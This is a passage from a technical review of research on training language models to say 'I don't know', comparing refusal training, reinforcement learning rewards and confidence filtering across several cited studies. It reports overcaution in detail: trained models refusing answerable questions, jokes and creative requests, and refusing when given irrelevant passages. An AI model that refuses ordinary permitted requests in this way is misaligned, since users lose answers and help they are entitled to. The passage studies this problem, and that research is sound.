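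A model could achieve both results without self-knowledge. The questions about later features mention items such as "copper horse armor" that do not appear in the older wiki. A simple program that counted words distinguished the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.80, which fell to 0.57 when Thakur and colleagues removed item names and other page titles. A model could therefore do well by learning to refuse questions that contain unfamiliar names.

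### When the prompt no longer mentions refusing

Yang and colleagues trained and tested the model with the same prompt, which told it that it was appropriate to apologise and decline if it did not know the answer. Their results therefore don't show whether the model would refuse without that reminder, which most people don't include when they ask a chatbot a question.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by removing the reminder. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. For short questions, they gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply in the wrong format. This worked well in their main tests, where Qwen3-4B, for example, went from refusing 54% of the unanswerable questions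 in SelfAware to more than 90%.

In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the other half did not. When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They therefore advise developers to put an explicit instruction to refuse in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's question.

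The training method may explain part of this result. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. If the model never refused without the instruction, the training had no such refusals to reward. The model could then learn that refusing is rewarded when the prompt mentions it, but learn nothing about refusing when the prompt doesn't. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its training examples contain refusals.

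The experiment concerns unanswerable questions, and Wang and colleagues describe it only briefly, so it is weak evidence about unknown facts. A model could also still be able to tell its likely errors from correct answers but no longer refuse on that basis, and a test that counts only refusals can't detect this. But zero refusals is hard to reconcile with a general skill that affects behaviour. It fits better with Moon's finding that one line in a prompt can cause most of a model's refusals.

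More favourably, the same study found that after training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the requests in FactScore, a test that asks for longer factual replies, where it would previously have written unsupported claims. Wang and colleagues interpret this as transfer from the short questions, because only those had an explicit reward for refusing. However, they also trained the model on long replies, which earned a reward only if every claim was correct. A refusal contains no false claims, so this training may also have encouraged refusals.

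### After further fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data. In *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model still admits ignorance afterwards. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which their developers had already trained to admit ignorance. They used two sets of made-up facts, one about business contracts and one about fictional authors, and fine-tuned each model on one set until it had memorised the facts almost perfectly. Then they asked it about the other set, which it had never seen, and about invented things such as an imaginary sport.

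One question was when Jaime Vasquez, one of the fictional authors, first felt drawn to writing. Before fine-tuning on the contracts, Llama replied that it could find no information on such a person. After fine-tuning, it answered "16". When trained with a widely used method that needs less computing power and trains a small set of added weights, it answered "1983".

Shen and colleagues scored each reply by how closely its meaning matched a list of typical admissions of ignorance. The highest score in practice is about 0.65, and replies below 0.5 usually contain no refusal. After ordinary fine-tuning, average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.47 across both models and all the tests. The models' internal states also changed. In Llama, the states for familiar and unseen facts formed separate groups before fine-tuning and overlapped afterwards. Fine-tuning may therefore have damaged more than the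 models' habit of admitting ignorance, although this comparison used only a two-dimensional projection of the states.

They could prevent most of the loss by training differently. Their method changes only a random subset of the weights. It also makes a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real one, and penalises the new model for responding to these copies differently from the original model:

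loss = fine-tuning loss + *α* × KL(original model's predictions ‖ new model's predictions)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. With this method the average scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.64, and the models still memorised the new facts. Changing only some of the weights, without the penalty, was much less reliable. The penalty probably helps because it trains the model not to start answering questions about one name after learning a fact about another.

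This erosion is not limited to made-up facts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces refusals to individual training examples, cites earlier research in which fine-tuning weakened refusals. Thakur and colleagues mention a similar decline after fine-tuning for reasoning. Shen and colleagues did not test models trained with R-Tuning or a similar method, so refusals learned that way might last longer or fade sooner. They also did not check whether models protected by their method had begun to refuse questions about real people those models knew about.

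## At the same answer rate, do refusal-trained models spot their errors better?

A developer can reduce false answers without refusal training by withholding the original model's least confident answers, a method called selective answering. If refusal training teaches a model something new about its own errors, it should produce fewer false answers than selective answering at the same answer rate.

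*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* contains the most thorough comparison so far. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed R-Tuning) used three open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. The models answered factual questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA without documents or search. For each of the nine pairs of model and dataset, the researchers tried three kinds of refusal training. One was the appending form of R-Tuning, with "I am unsure" counted as a refusal. The other two, TruthRL and UCPO, use reinforcement learning and treat correct answers, refusals and errors separately.

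Each trained model was compared with its original model, whose answers were filtered to match the trained model's answer rate. On TriviaQA, for example, R-Tuning produced a version of Qwen3-8B that answered 60% of the questions and got 18.9% of those wrong. Among the 60% of the original model's answers with the lowest semantic entropy, only 8.6% were wrong.

The table gives the mean risk over all nine pairs. The last two columns are for a model trained only to answer correctly.

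| Method | Mean answer rate | Refusal-trained model | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 28.98% | 23.61% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 41% | 31.96% | 24.63% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.93% | 31.29% | 31.46% | 27.39% | 26.04% |

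Answer rates differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Filtering the original model by semantic entropy gave a lower risk than R-Tuning in all nine pairs and a lower risk than UCPO in eight. The probe gave a lower risk than R-Tuning in eight.

This doesn't prove that R-Tuning taught the models to refuse the wrong questions, because training on facts they didn't know may also have made their answers worse. Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects only for TruthRL.

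### Where TruthRL's advantage came from

TruthRL stands out because its mean risk was more than four percentage points below that of the filtered original model. Its results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA show why its risk was lower. Out of every 1,000 questions, the original model got about 398 wrong. The TruthRL version refused 273 questions, including 235 of those 398. Using semantic entropy to withhold 273 of the original model's answers removed 237 errors, so the two methods were almost equally good at choosing what to leave unanswered. But among the 727 questions it answered, the TruthRL version had changed 45 more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. It therefore made 118 errors, while the filtered original model made 161 in the same number of answers.

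The same pattern holds across all nine pairs. The next table gives the average share of refused questions that the original model had answered wrongly, which is the measure of distinguishing ability in the earlier formula. I calculated the figures for random refusal and the probe from the published risks. The others are averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

| How the refused questions were chosen | Share the original model got wrong |
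|---|---|
| At random | about 55% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 59.47% |
| P(True) | 74.84% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| Probe | about 85% |

TruthRL and semantic entropy were within 1.4 percentage points of each other in all nine pairs, and semantic entropy was ahead in six. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. Its net gain in corrected answers averaged 5.07% of the questions it answered and was positive in every pair.

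Log-probability, the simplest measure of confidence, did little better than chance, and on PopQA it did slightly worse than chance for both Qwen models. This is probably largely because all three models reasoned before answering. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that after reasoning, the probability of the final answer mostly reflects whether it agrees with the reasoning. If a model's reasoning leads to "Thorin", the model will almost certainly write "Thorin" next, whether or not that is right. A study that compared refusal training only with log-probability could therefore make the training look much better than it is.

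The favourable reading of these results is that TruthRL taught the models to act on a useful signal. Their refusals were much better chosen than refusals based on log-probability, and better chosen than those based on P(True) in every pair. The models also made each decision in a single pass, whereas semantic entropy required ten extra answers to every question and a comparison of their meanings.

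The less favourable reading is that TruthRL added nothing to what could already be read from the original model. The probe is a relevant comparison because it also needs only one pass. Fitting it requires a few thousand graded answers, but TruthRL also needs graded answers for its rewards. The probe's success means that most of the information needed to choose these refusals was available before refusal training.

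I think both readings are right, because they answer different questions. A model that used to guess and now refuses on good grounds has changed in a way that matters to its users. But training seems to have connected an existing signal to the words "I don't know", as Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma, rather than created a new ability. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the original models chose their refusals when simply told that they could refuse, so their results can't show how much the models' behaviour improved.

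Two methods can also catch the same number of errors without catching the same ones. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time, like the one about Santa Anna. TruthRL might catch some of these but miss some errors that semantic entropy catches. Comparing the individual questions each method refused would help show whether they catch the same errors.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

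If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, training that doesn't teach refusal should be able to produce them too. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer. They then withheld answers when confidence fell below a threshold.

The training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. It also lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the filtered original model, by 3.55 points on average. Combining the training with a probe that chose which answers to withhold gave the lowest mean risk in every row of the first table.

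Accuracy training with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL on average, but that advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for refusing, which gave 27 comparisons. Accuracy training with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of them, and its average advantage across all 27 was 1.49 points. The gap was 5.05 points on Qwen3-8B, while TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models, by 0.30 points.

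Accuracy training also often made the model's own confidence signals worse at ranking answers, especially in Llama on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A probe refitted after the training kept most of its ability to rank them. A developer who trains a model further but keeps the old confidence measure could therefore lose some of the benefit without noticing.

For Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues also combined the approaches by fitting a probe to the answers TruthRL still gave and withholding the least confident ones. On TriviaQA, this did about as well as accuracy training with a probe. On the other two datasets, it sometimes did better at low answer rates but did worse near TruthRL's own answer rate. Trained refusals may therefore occasionally catch errors that a probe alone misses, though better answers to the remaining questions could also explain the gains.

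A threshold is also more practical because moving it changes the answer rate without retraining. Changing TruthRL's reward for refusing from −0.5 to 0.5 required training a new model and moved the answer rate by less than five points in eight of the nine pairs. In a wider test on Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered nearly everything when a refusal earned the same −1 as an error. Raising that reward to −0.9 cut the answer rate sharply, and further increases had little consistent effect.

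### How favourable were the test conditions?

All of these tests used kinds of question the models had seen in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, on 5,000 or 10,000 of its questions, and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. Training on similar questions should have helped both the refusal-trained models and the probe. Semantic entropy had no such training, but TruthRL still only matched it.

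With this design, we also can't tell whether TruthRL's 84% reflects self-knowledge or a sense of which trivia questions look hard. Nor can we infer from the results which method would do best on an unfamiliar subject, where the trained refusals and the probe might both get worse.

Errors in marking probably matter less. The program that marked the answers agreed with people on 91% of 300 sampled outputs. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it gave no credit for a correct answer, and it did so about equally often before and after training. The published risks may therefore be somewhat too high, but these errors should affect comparisons between methods much less.

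In a smaller experiment with a similar result, Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to refuse. The trained model chose which questions to refuse slightly less well than a threshold on the original model's P(IK) did, and the gap was larger for a threshold on P(True).

### A large rise in refusals with worse selection

The Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues shows that a model with a high rate of correct refusals can also refuse many answerable questions. The smaller Trust-Align model refused 89% of the questions about later features, but also more than half of the answerable ones. Training raised the larger model, with 7 billion weights, from 57.0% to 89.7% correct refusals, but it then attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. Judging from the published accuracy figures, the original models had attempted about 98% and 96% of the answerable questions.

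Sensitivity, calculated as before, fell from about 1.6 to 1.1 for the smaller model and from about 1.9 to 1.1 for the larger. Training made both models much more likely to refuse but worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

After refusal training, the answers the models still gave were no more reliable overall. The smaller model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 50.3% to 52.2%, while the larger model's fell from 60.5% to 57.4%. A model that refuses more than half of the questions it used to answer should become considerably more accurate on the rest if it keeps answering the ones it knows.

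These figures are nearly flat because two opposite changes almost cancelled out, as we can work out from the scores that Thakur and colleagues report. The original smaller model would have scored about 57% on the 305 questions that its trained version attempted, and the original larger model about 65% on the corresponding 299. So leaving out the refused questions should have raised accuracy somewhat. But the trained models scored about 4.5 and 8 points lower on the remaining questions than the original models would have. Trust-Align therefore made the answers worse, whereas TruthRL had improved them.

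Trust-Align, however, trains models to rely only on the supplied documents, while the test also gives credit for facts they remember. An instruction alone can have a similar effect. When Thakur and colleagues told six other open models, in nine configurations, to answer only from a supplied passage, the models declined 93–99% of the later-feature questions and 33–78% of the answerable ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because those models received a single passage, which was the right one less than half the time. Still, Trust-Align's refusals may mostly reflect a strict rule about documents, so they are weak evidence about whether training can teach a model the limits of its own memory.

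### Gains from training confidence

The clearest improvements in telling correct answers from errors come from a related kind of training, in which the model answers every question and states how confident it is. A program can then replace low-confidence answers with refusals.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in this way on mathematics problems. One version of their reward was

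reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the model's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. The best policy for the model is to answer as well as it can and to state its true chance of being right.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.715 to 0.902. Training for accuracy alone raised it to 0.786, so some of the gain came from practice at mathematics. AUROC also rose on SimpleQA, a set of factual trivia questions, from 0.561 to 0.704, while accuracy slipped from 6.2% to 5.8%. Better answers can't explain that gain, and neither can learning which trivia questions are hard, because the training contained no trivia.

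It is less clear that the training created the ability. Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original model's stated confidence, which was far too high and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. They did not test semantic entropy or a probe on the original model, so the training may have taught it to report a signal those methods could already have found. Another of their results fits this explanation. During training, a separate network learned to predict whether each answer would be correct. On SimpleQA, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.734, slightly better than the confidence the other model had learned to state.

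They also tried, without success, to train the decision to refuse directly, by putting a required level of confidence in the prompt and penalising errors accordingly. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the stated level, and it refused too much even when the prompt set the penalty for errors to zero.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that rewards like the one above push confidence towards 0 or 1 on each question separately, although what matters in use is how the answers rank against each other. Their method, CARE, pools the answers to many questions and sorts them by confidence. For a tolerated error rate such as 5%, it finds the confidence threshold that lets through the most answers without exceeding that rate. It then rewards the model for placing correct answers above the threshold and wrong ones below it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the reward depends on the squared distance from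 it, a correct answer with confidence 0.7 earns 0.04, and one with confidence 0.3 loses 0.04.

The measure was the share of questions a model could answer with an error rate of at most 5%. After training on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, this share was 23.6% on datasets the model had not trained on, compared with 12.3% for an earlier method that judges each answer separately. After training on mathematics, it was 42.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 0.8% for the earlier method.

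The second comparison exaggerates the difference. If a model gives all its most confident answers the same score and more than 5% of them are wrong, no threshold can separate them and the share falls to zero. This happened to several of the rival methods on mathematics, where their share was exactly zero. The area under the risk–coverage curve is less sensitive to this problem, and it fell from 19.3% to 12.5%. Both models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly, so the fall still reflects a substantial improvement in ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

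Rodriguez and Rohrbach also compared CARE with a separate classifier that judged the answers of an accuracy-trained model. On mathematics, the classifier came close to CARE, with 33.6% of questions answerable at 5% risk and an almost identical area under the curve. But when they tested both mathematics-trained systems on general knowledge and reasoning, only 1.5% of questions were answerable at that risk with the classifier, against 15.9% with CARE. The two models' accuracies were similar, at 52.5% and 53.6%. This is the best evidence here that training can teach a model to spot its errors better than a separate classifier does, at least on unfamiliar subjects. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to semantic entropy, which needs no training and so does not depend on transfer between subjects.

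One result favours training refusals directly. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and a fixed penalty for an error. On competition mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% of all problems, and the model still solved 87.6%. They also trained a model to state its confidence and withheld its uncertain answers. Models trained to refuse, with various penalties, scored more points than this model whenever errors carried a penalty, and their lead was largest when the penalty was high.

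This result contradicts the idea that a threshold always does at least as well. However, the comparison was by points, not at the same answer rate, so a model could win by refusing more often, answering better or choosing its refusals better. Mathematics may also suit refusal training more than factual recall does. A model can detect an error in a proof or a disagreement between two calculations, but reasoning longer about Kalai's birthday gives it nothing to check the date against.

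## Why do refusal-trained models decline questions they can answer?

After training that replaced uncertain answers with refusals, LLaMA-7B refused almost half of the questions it had originally answered correctly in new ParaRel domains. The loss can also be large on familiar kinds of question. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which refusal training cut correct answers from 45% to 29% of questions on TriviaQA, and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions.

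A model might decline questions it can answer because it can't tell its correct answers from its errors, in which case better training examples would not help. It might also have learned from bad examples. Researchers have found several faults in the usual training method, and most involve the choice of which questions to pair with "I don't know" as the target answer.

### One sampled answer makes a noisy label

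Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly in 60% of its samples. If a researcher samples one answer per question and makes "I don't know" the training target whenever that answer is wrong, about 40 of the questions would get refusals, although the model knows all 100 equally well.

The model can learn from these examples only that it should refuse such questions about 40% of the time, but that can be enough to make it refuse every time. Suppose that on a new question of this kind it gives "I don't know" a probability of 40% and divides the other 60% among possible answers in the same proportions as before training. The correct answer, which was the most likely reply before training at 60%, now has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the most likely reply is a refusal.

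Testing each question only once also counts some lucky guesses as knowledge. A question the model gets right one time in ten has a 10% chance of being labelled known. Sampling more answers reduces these errors. If the researcher takes ten answers and counts a question as known when at least half are correct, the chance of mislabelling a question the model gets right 60% of the time falls from 40% to about 17%.

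Zhu and colleagues call it a static conflict when similar questions have opposite targets, one an answer and the other a refusal. To measure this, they recorded the model's internal state for each question. For each question marked for refusal, they found the most similar question marked for an answer, and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity between the two states was above 0.97 (1 means they point in the same direction). Conflicts were common when the labels depended only on whether the model answered correctly. They became rarer when the researchers also selected questions by the model's certainty, though the improvement was smaller on TriviaQA. Their explanation is that a tiny change in the internal state can switch an answer from right to wrong, while certainty changes gradually.

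However, training targets can conflict even when the labels are correct. Cheang and colleagues found that a model's internal states during associated errors are much like those during correct answers. If a model always gives the same wrong years for Santa Anna's vice-presidency, "I don't know" is the right target, but it will still conflict with the targets of similar questions that the model answers correctly, and taking more samples would not remove that conflict.

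### Labels that go out of date

Labels made before training go out of date as the model changes. The model can become able to answer a question whose label is still "I don't know", which Zhu and colleagues call a dynamic conflict.

To find such questions in advance, they use rehearsal training, a short round of fine-tuning on questions that the model already answers almost perfectly. This adds few new facts, so any change in performance on other questions should mostly come from how well the model uses what it already stores. They rehearsed LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 MMLU questions and then retested it on all 14,042. The model had originally given the correct option a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions, and that probability rose on 69% of them. On TriviaQA, where they measured the share of correct samples instead, the corresponding figure was only 12%, rising to 23% with rehearsal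 on 8,000 questions.

The 69% probably overstates the problem, because it includes any rise in the correct option's probability, even one that leaves the answer wrong. Where that probability had started at 50% or more, it rose on only 13% of the MMLU questions. So rehearsal may have partly made the model's probabilities less extreme, without giving it many new correct answers. The jump in LLaMA-7B's accuracy on ParaRel after ordinary fine-tuning is better evidence that labels can go out of date.

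### Filtering out both conflicts

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, has two stages. In the first, they measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question before and after a round of rehearsal training. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers. In the second stage, they discard the questions that the model answered poorly but improved on during rehearsal. From the rest, they keep the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown questions with the least certain answers, and train the original model on these.

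The table shows results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as percentages of all questions. The model refused most of the remaining questions. It was trained on MMLU for the first test and on TriviaQA for the other two, so Natural Questions was a new dataset.

| Method | MMLU: correct / wrong | TriviaQA: correct / wrong | Natural Questions: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
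| Prompt that allows refusal, no training | 50.0 / 17.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| Refusal training, labels from correctness only | 63.9 / 21.6 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| Refusal training, certainty filter only | 57.5 / 15.3 | 49.1 / 18.0 | 22.3 / 41.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

To compare the methods, Zhu and colleagues use a score on which random refusal earns zero:

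score = correct − wrong × (original correct ÷ original wrong)

CRaFT beat training on correctness alone in all eight comparisons, which covered two models and four datasets. But in seven of them, the models trained with CRaFT gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. On MMLU, for example, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's rate of correct answers was 10.6 percentage points lower with CRaFT than with correctness-only training, and its rate of wrong answers was 12 points lower. This may be worthwhile, but a method meant to fix over-refusal should not usually leave the model with fewer correct answers. Including the two versions of CRaFT that used only one of its filters, there were 24 comparisons with correctness-only training, and no model gave both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones in any of them.

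The certainty filter picks the least certain wrong answers as examples for refusal, so it tends to leave out confident errors. The training data then contain few examples of the mistakes that are hardest for the model to recognise.

*GRAIT* (2025) describes a later method that selects examples by their gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights. The paper reports fewer hallucinations and better overall performance than with earlier methods.

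### Leaving out the questions near the boundary

An and colleagues use the model's internal states to decide which examples to leave out. In their method, GeoDe, they first ask the model 10,000 trivia questions and train a probe to predict from its internal states which ones it answers correctly. The probe draws a flat boundary between known and unknown questions. For a new question with internal state *x*, the distance from the boundary is

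distance = |*w* · *x* + *b*| ÷ |*w*|

where *w* and *b* are the numbers the probe has learned. They then measure the remaining training questions and keep only the quarter farthest from the boundary. Questions on the known side keep their correct answers, and those on the unknown side get "I don't know". Among the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so it could barely tell which ones the model would get right.

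An and colleagues score the model's answers and refusals separately, and each score penalises both misses and false alarms. When the probe read the state just before the answer, GeoDe beat R-Tuning on both scores in six of eight comparisons. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer score rose from 77.3 to 80.9 and its refusal score from 71.6 to 73.7.

These scores don't show how many errors and over-refusals there were, but we can estimate both if we assume that training turned no correct answers into wrong ones. By this estimate, Llama improved on TriviaQA mainly by refusing fewer of the questions it originally got right (from about 34% to 29%), while the share of its original errors that it refused fell from 92% to 90%. Qwen3-8B improved mainly by refusing more of its original errors (from 79% to 85%), while its over-refusals stayed at about 28%.

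When An and colleagues supplied models with passages that included added distracting text, one version of GeoDe gave more correct answers than R-Tuning (53.4% against 50.4%) and fewer wrong ones (13.0% against 15.3%). Better-chosen refusals should produce both improvements, but better reading of the passages could also explain them. In the other three comparisons of this kind, GeoDe gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

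Noisy labels seem to cause only some of the unnecessary refusals. When An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary between known and unknown, its combined score on TriviaQA was 73.2, compared with 75.0 with ordinary R-Tuning and 77.6 with only the farthest quarter. If bad labels caused most of the failures, training on the most ambiguous questions should have done much more harm.

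The stricter version of R-Tuning keeps a question only if all ten sampled answers are correct or all ten are wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the chance of keeping it is less than 1%. This version scored 76.2, so nearly half of GeoDe's gain over ordinary R-Tuning was possible without access to the model's internal states, though it required sampling ten answers to every question.

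The proportion of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model declines. An and colleagues varied this proportion in training sets of 20,000 examples and found that a larger share of answered questions led to more correct answers and more wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every answer in all their refusal training, which may have made their models especially cautious. An and colleagues conclude that this kind of training cannot eliminate both over-refusals and hallucinations.

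### Fitting the answers to what the model knows

Becker and colleagues changed the training replies instead of selecting questions. They compared several ways of limiting the replies to facts the model knows, and the variant they call Recall Rewrite led to the most refusals. In this variant, a second language model splits each reply into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the reply without the claims that fail this test, or replaces it with a refusal if it judges that too little is left.

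After this training, Qwen3-4B refused to write 252 of 500 biographies, while no other variant refused more than 14. Most of these refusals were reasonable. When a model with ordinary fine-tuning wrote about the same 252 people, less than 40% of its claims were true for 224 of them. The refusals were less reasonable on a broader set of 500 subjects. The model refused 55 of these, including 8 that the ordinary model had described with at least 70% accuracy. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were correct.

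Becker and colleagues also used UnknownBench, which contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that are for unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. We can use these to calculate how many answerable questions the model refused.

| Part of UnknownBench | Training | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
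|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (false premises) | ordinary | 83.1% | 56.6% | 12% |
| FalseQA (false premises) | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 23% |
| NEC (invented concepts) | ordinary | 79.0% | 43.9% | 12% |
| NEC (invented concepts) | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 27% |
| RefuNQ (real questions with an invented noun) | ordinary | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24% |
| RefuNQ (real questions with an invented noun) | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47% |

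Recall Rewrite had the highest recall and the lowest precision of any variant on every part. Its sensitivity was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning on FalseQA (about 1.1 versus 1.4), about the same on NEC (1.0), and higher on RefuNQ (0.9 versus 0.7). On these questions, the training mostly made the model more likely to refuse.

Some of its over-refusals have a more ordinary cause, which is that the training data substituted refusals for replies that had lost few or no factual claims. Of the 302 refusals in the data, 114 replaced replies that had lost at most a quarter of their claims, and 7 replaced replies that had lost none. A request for Python code to generate a number sequence was paired with a refusal because one of the reply's 16 claims had failed the test. "Tell me a funny joke!" was also paired with a refusal. The trained model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following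 instructions, and most of the 30 asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing. Becker and colleagues suggest never substituting a refusal when the reply has lost no claims.

Even ten answers per claim can give a misleading result if the questions are poor. For the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, all five questions asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the model's ten answers gave the right year, but three named the wrong city, so the claim failed.

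### When the supplied passages are irrelevant

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, but sometimes none of the documents are useful. A model that knows the answer could ignore them, but it may refuse because they don't contain the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* measured this with Qwen-2.5-7B. "Known" questions are those the model could usually answer without documents. The figures for unknown questions are calculated from the published scores.

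| Training | Known refused, no passages | Known refused, ten irrelevant passages | Unknown refused, ten irrelevant passages | Known refused, one relevant passage among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% | 37% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 11% | 68% | 76% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning with irrelevant passages | 4% | 27% | 58% | 17% |

Before R-Tuning, the model, when given ten irrelevant passages, refused questions it knew the answer to about as often as questions it didn't. R-Tuning roughly doubled both refusal rates and only slightly improved the model's choice of which questions to refuse. The training had taught the model to refuse, but not how to handle irrelevant passages.

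The third method puts irrelevant passages into the training prompts. The target is still the answer if the model knows it and "I don't know" otherwise, so treating irrelevant passages as a reason to refuse no longer reduces the loss. The share of known questions the model refused fell to 27%, below the untrained model's rate, while the share of unknown questions it refused rose to 58%. Of the changes to training examples covered here, this one most clearly improved which questions the model refused. But the model still refused 17% of known questions when one of the passages contained the answer, probably because it had never seen a useful passage in training.

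Passages can also make models refuse correctly more often. In the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, adding five passages significantly increased correct refusals in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

A system can avoid some over-refusals without further training by checking the model's confidence with and without the passages. If the model is confident without them, the system uses that answer. Compared with a single confidence threshold, this cut over-refusals from 46% to 18% and wrong answers to known questions from 10% to 6% for the model trained with irrelevant passages.

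### How much do better labels improve the choice?

If cleaner labels reduced over-refusals without letting more errors through, part of the evidence that refusal training only makes models refuse more would be due to a faulty training method. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* provides a fairly direct test, because it compares its method with R-Tuning using the same model, data and "I don't know" token. Its method adds the token only when all five sampled answers are wrong, so a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time would get the token only about 1% of the time.

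From the published scores, we can work out how often each model added the token to correct and to wrong answers:

| Dataset | R-Tuning: correct / wrong answers flagged | Sensitivity | New method: correct / wrong answers flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% / 90% | 1.25 | 11% / 56% | 1.37 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 75% / 90% | 0.57 | 22% / 51% | 0.81 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 44% / 74% | 0.77 | 4% / 22% | 1.02 |

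Needless flags fell sharply, but so did justified ones. Sensitivity rose by 0.1 to 0.25 on all three datasets, so the trained model became somewhat better at choosing which questions to flag. Most of the change, though, came from the model becoming less willing to express doubt. The stricter labelling rule probably had more effect than the lower weight on poorly known questions, because needless flags on HaluEval had already fallen to 22% when every example had equal weight.

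The training recipe therefore explains some over-refusals, and a few of the faults it causes, such as refusing to tell jokes, are unrelated to whether a model can recognise its own ignorance. But cleaner labels alone have only modestly improved how well models choose what to refuse, and they don't help much with confident errors. Developers can also penalise needless refusals by training on pairs of better and worse replies, but this can fail too, for example by making the model refuse constantly.

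None of these studies compares its improved training with a baseline that withholds the original model's least confident answers so that both answer the same share of questions. R-Tuning did worse than this baseline in the comparison by the other Zhang and colleagues, and nobody has yet shown that cleaner labels would make it do as well.

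## Do preference optimisation and reinforcement learning do better than training by example?

Training by example teaches a model to produce one particular reply to each question. When that reply is a correct answer, the loss depends only on how likely the model is to give it, so the loss is the same whether the model would otherwise have refused or said something false. The labels can also go out of date during training.

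Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning might do better than training by example. In preference optimisation, each question comes with a better reply and a worse one. If the model can answer the question, the worse reply can be a refusal, so training directly discourages the model from refusing questions it can answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's current replies. If the model becomes able to answer a question halfway through the run, training starts to reward it for answering, and nobody has to write a new label. Both methods can also use the model's own answers, which avoids training it to state facts it can't recall.

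The common form of preference optimisation is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the run:

loss = −ln σ(*β* × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the better reply) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the worse reply)])

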